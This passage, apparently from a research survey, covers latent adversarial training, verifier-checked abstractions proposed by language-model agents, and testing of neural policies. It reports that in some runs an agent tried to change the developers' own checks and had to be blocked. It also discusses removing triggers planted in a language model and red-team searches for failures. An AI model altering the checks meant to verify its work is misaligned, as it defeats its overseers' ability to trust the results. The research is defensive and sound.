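Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The search is fast because it can follow gradients, which a search over text can't do directly because text consists of separate tokens. A related method changes the numbers that represent each token, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes it as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text.

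As Casper and colleagues point out, some activations cannot come from a real input. Suppose the first part has one input x and two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). At most one of them can be positive, so no input produces the activations (1, 1), and any failure an adversary finds there is spurious. Casper and colleagues limit changed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples. But if the batch consists of the inputs 1 and −1, which produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the limit does not exclude (1, 1).

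A search through all possible activations would include every activation that a real input can produce. The limit ε removes this guarantee, because an unusual input may produce activations far from those of any training example. The method can therefore miss real failures as well as report spurious ones.

The method still worked fairly well as a defence. It usually gave better resistance to new kinds of attack than training on altered inputs did, and reduced ordinary performance less. When Casper and colleagues used it to remove triggers they had planted in a language model, it did better than the other method on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings made a trigger harder to remove.

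No published work appears to refine the search after a false alarm. Casper and colleagues train on the changed activations whether or not a real input could cause them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) uses an adversary that aims for specific bad behaviour, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a similar set-up with changes at four layers, but neither describes checking whether a real input could cause the changes. This may not matter much in training, which aims to make the model robust, but a red team has to show the developer an input that causes the failure.

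Even a long search for a matching prompt could not prove that none exists, so refinement would need a rule that holds for all real activations and excludes the false activation. In the small example, the rule is "at least one neuron is zero". No current verifier could prove such a rule for a model with billions of parameters.

A tester can also search the internal representation of a separate image generator. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) mixes the representations of two images and trains a second network to detect unrealistic results. The generator turns each mixture into an image, so the tester can run the real classifier on it. A candidate may look unnatural, but it is always an input the classifier can receive.

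### Letting a language model write the abstraction

A language model can propose a simplification in seconds, and a verifier can then check it. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) applies this approach to ordinary C programs. Its agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, isolates one function and replaces the functions it calls with simple rules about what they can return.

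In their worked example, a helper function should turn any 16-bit number into a number from 0 to 10. It reverses the sign of negative numbers and reduces anything above 10 to 10. But the smallest 16-bit number, −32,768, has no positive counterpart, because the largest is 32,767. Reversing its sign gives −32,768 again, and the helper returns −10. The agent reaches this error in four rounds:

| Round | What the rule lets the helper return | Failure found by the verifier | Result of the replay |
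|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any 16-bit number | Input 0, returned −67 | Spurious |
| 2 | −10 to 10 | Input 0, returned −4 | Spurious |
| 3 | 0 to 10, or −10 | Input 0, returned −10 | Spurious |
| 4 | 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | Input −32,768, returned −10 | Real |

Before the agent may use a rule, the verifier checks it against the real helper for all possible inputs. The agent could easily have proposed "0 to 10" in the third round, since that is what the helper is supposed to return. This rule would have hidden the bug, but the verifier would have rejected it with −32,768 as the counterexample. The proof therefore does not depend on the language model's reasoning. Another check rejects a "safe" verdict if the rules contradict each other in a way that lets no run finish.

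Shanmuganathan and colleagues tried the agent on three known bugs in the data-transfer program curl and the software library libuv. The verifier found all three, and replays prevented 11 false reports. It proved one of the repaired versions safe and reached no verdict on the other two. The replay covers only the isolated function, so it does not show that the whole program can call the function with the replayed values. The agent may keep proposing rules that are too loose, so the loop is not guaranteed to end. In some runs, the agent tried to change the developers' own checks, and the researchers had to block it from doing so.

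How the agent receives a false alarm seems to matter. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* uses short hints that give the input, the value the rule allowed and the value the real function returns. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), a language model proposes loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Adding the verifier's full counterexamples to the prompt did not help and often made results worse, especially with smaller models. The paper attributes this to the longer prompt and instead gives the model a compact record of statements the verifier has already disproved.

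The same approach could supply predicates for a small neural policy, although these studies do not try it. A language model given a description of the task might propose the rule "the car brakes whenever v > d". Existing network verifiers can check rules like this, which concern a single decision, without a model of the environment, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains. If the rule held, it could replace the network in a search over whole sequences of decisions. *Quokka* (2025) uses a similar pair of checks for programs, testing whether the proposed statement is true and whether the safety property follows from it. If the verifier cannot decide, the method draws no conclusion.

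No verifier could check a rule about a language-model agent's policy, but a tester can test proposed predicates on examples. *ADVENT* (2026) does this in a system that learns logical rules. A language model invents predicates such as "this train has a red car", a logic program evaluates them on positive and negative examples, and the language model revises those that do not separate the two. A tester with logs of an agent's runs could use the runs that failed and those that did not as the two sets of examples. A predicate that separates these runs might still miss a kind of failure absent from the logs.

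The agent's tools are a better target for proof, because many of them are ordinary programs. If the source code is available, a verifier could check that a simplified email or file service allows everything the real one does. Shanmuganathan and colleagues note that this may be impossible when the code is unavailable, as it usually is for a commercial web service.
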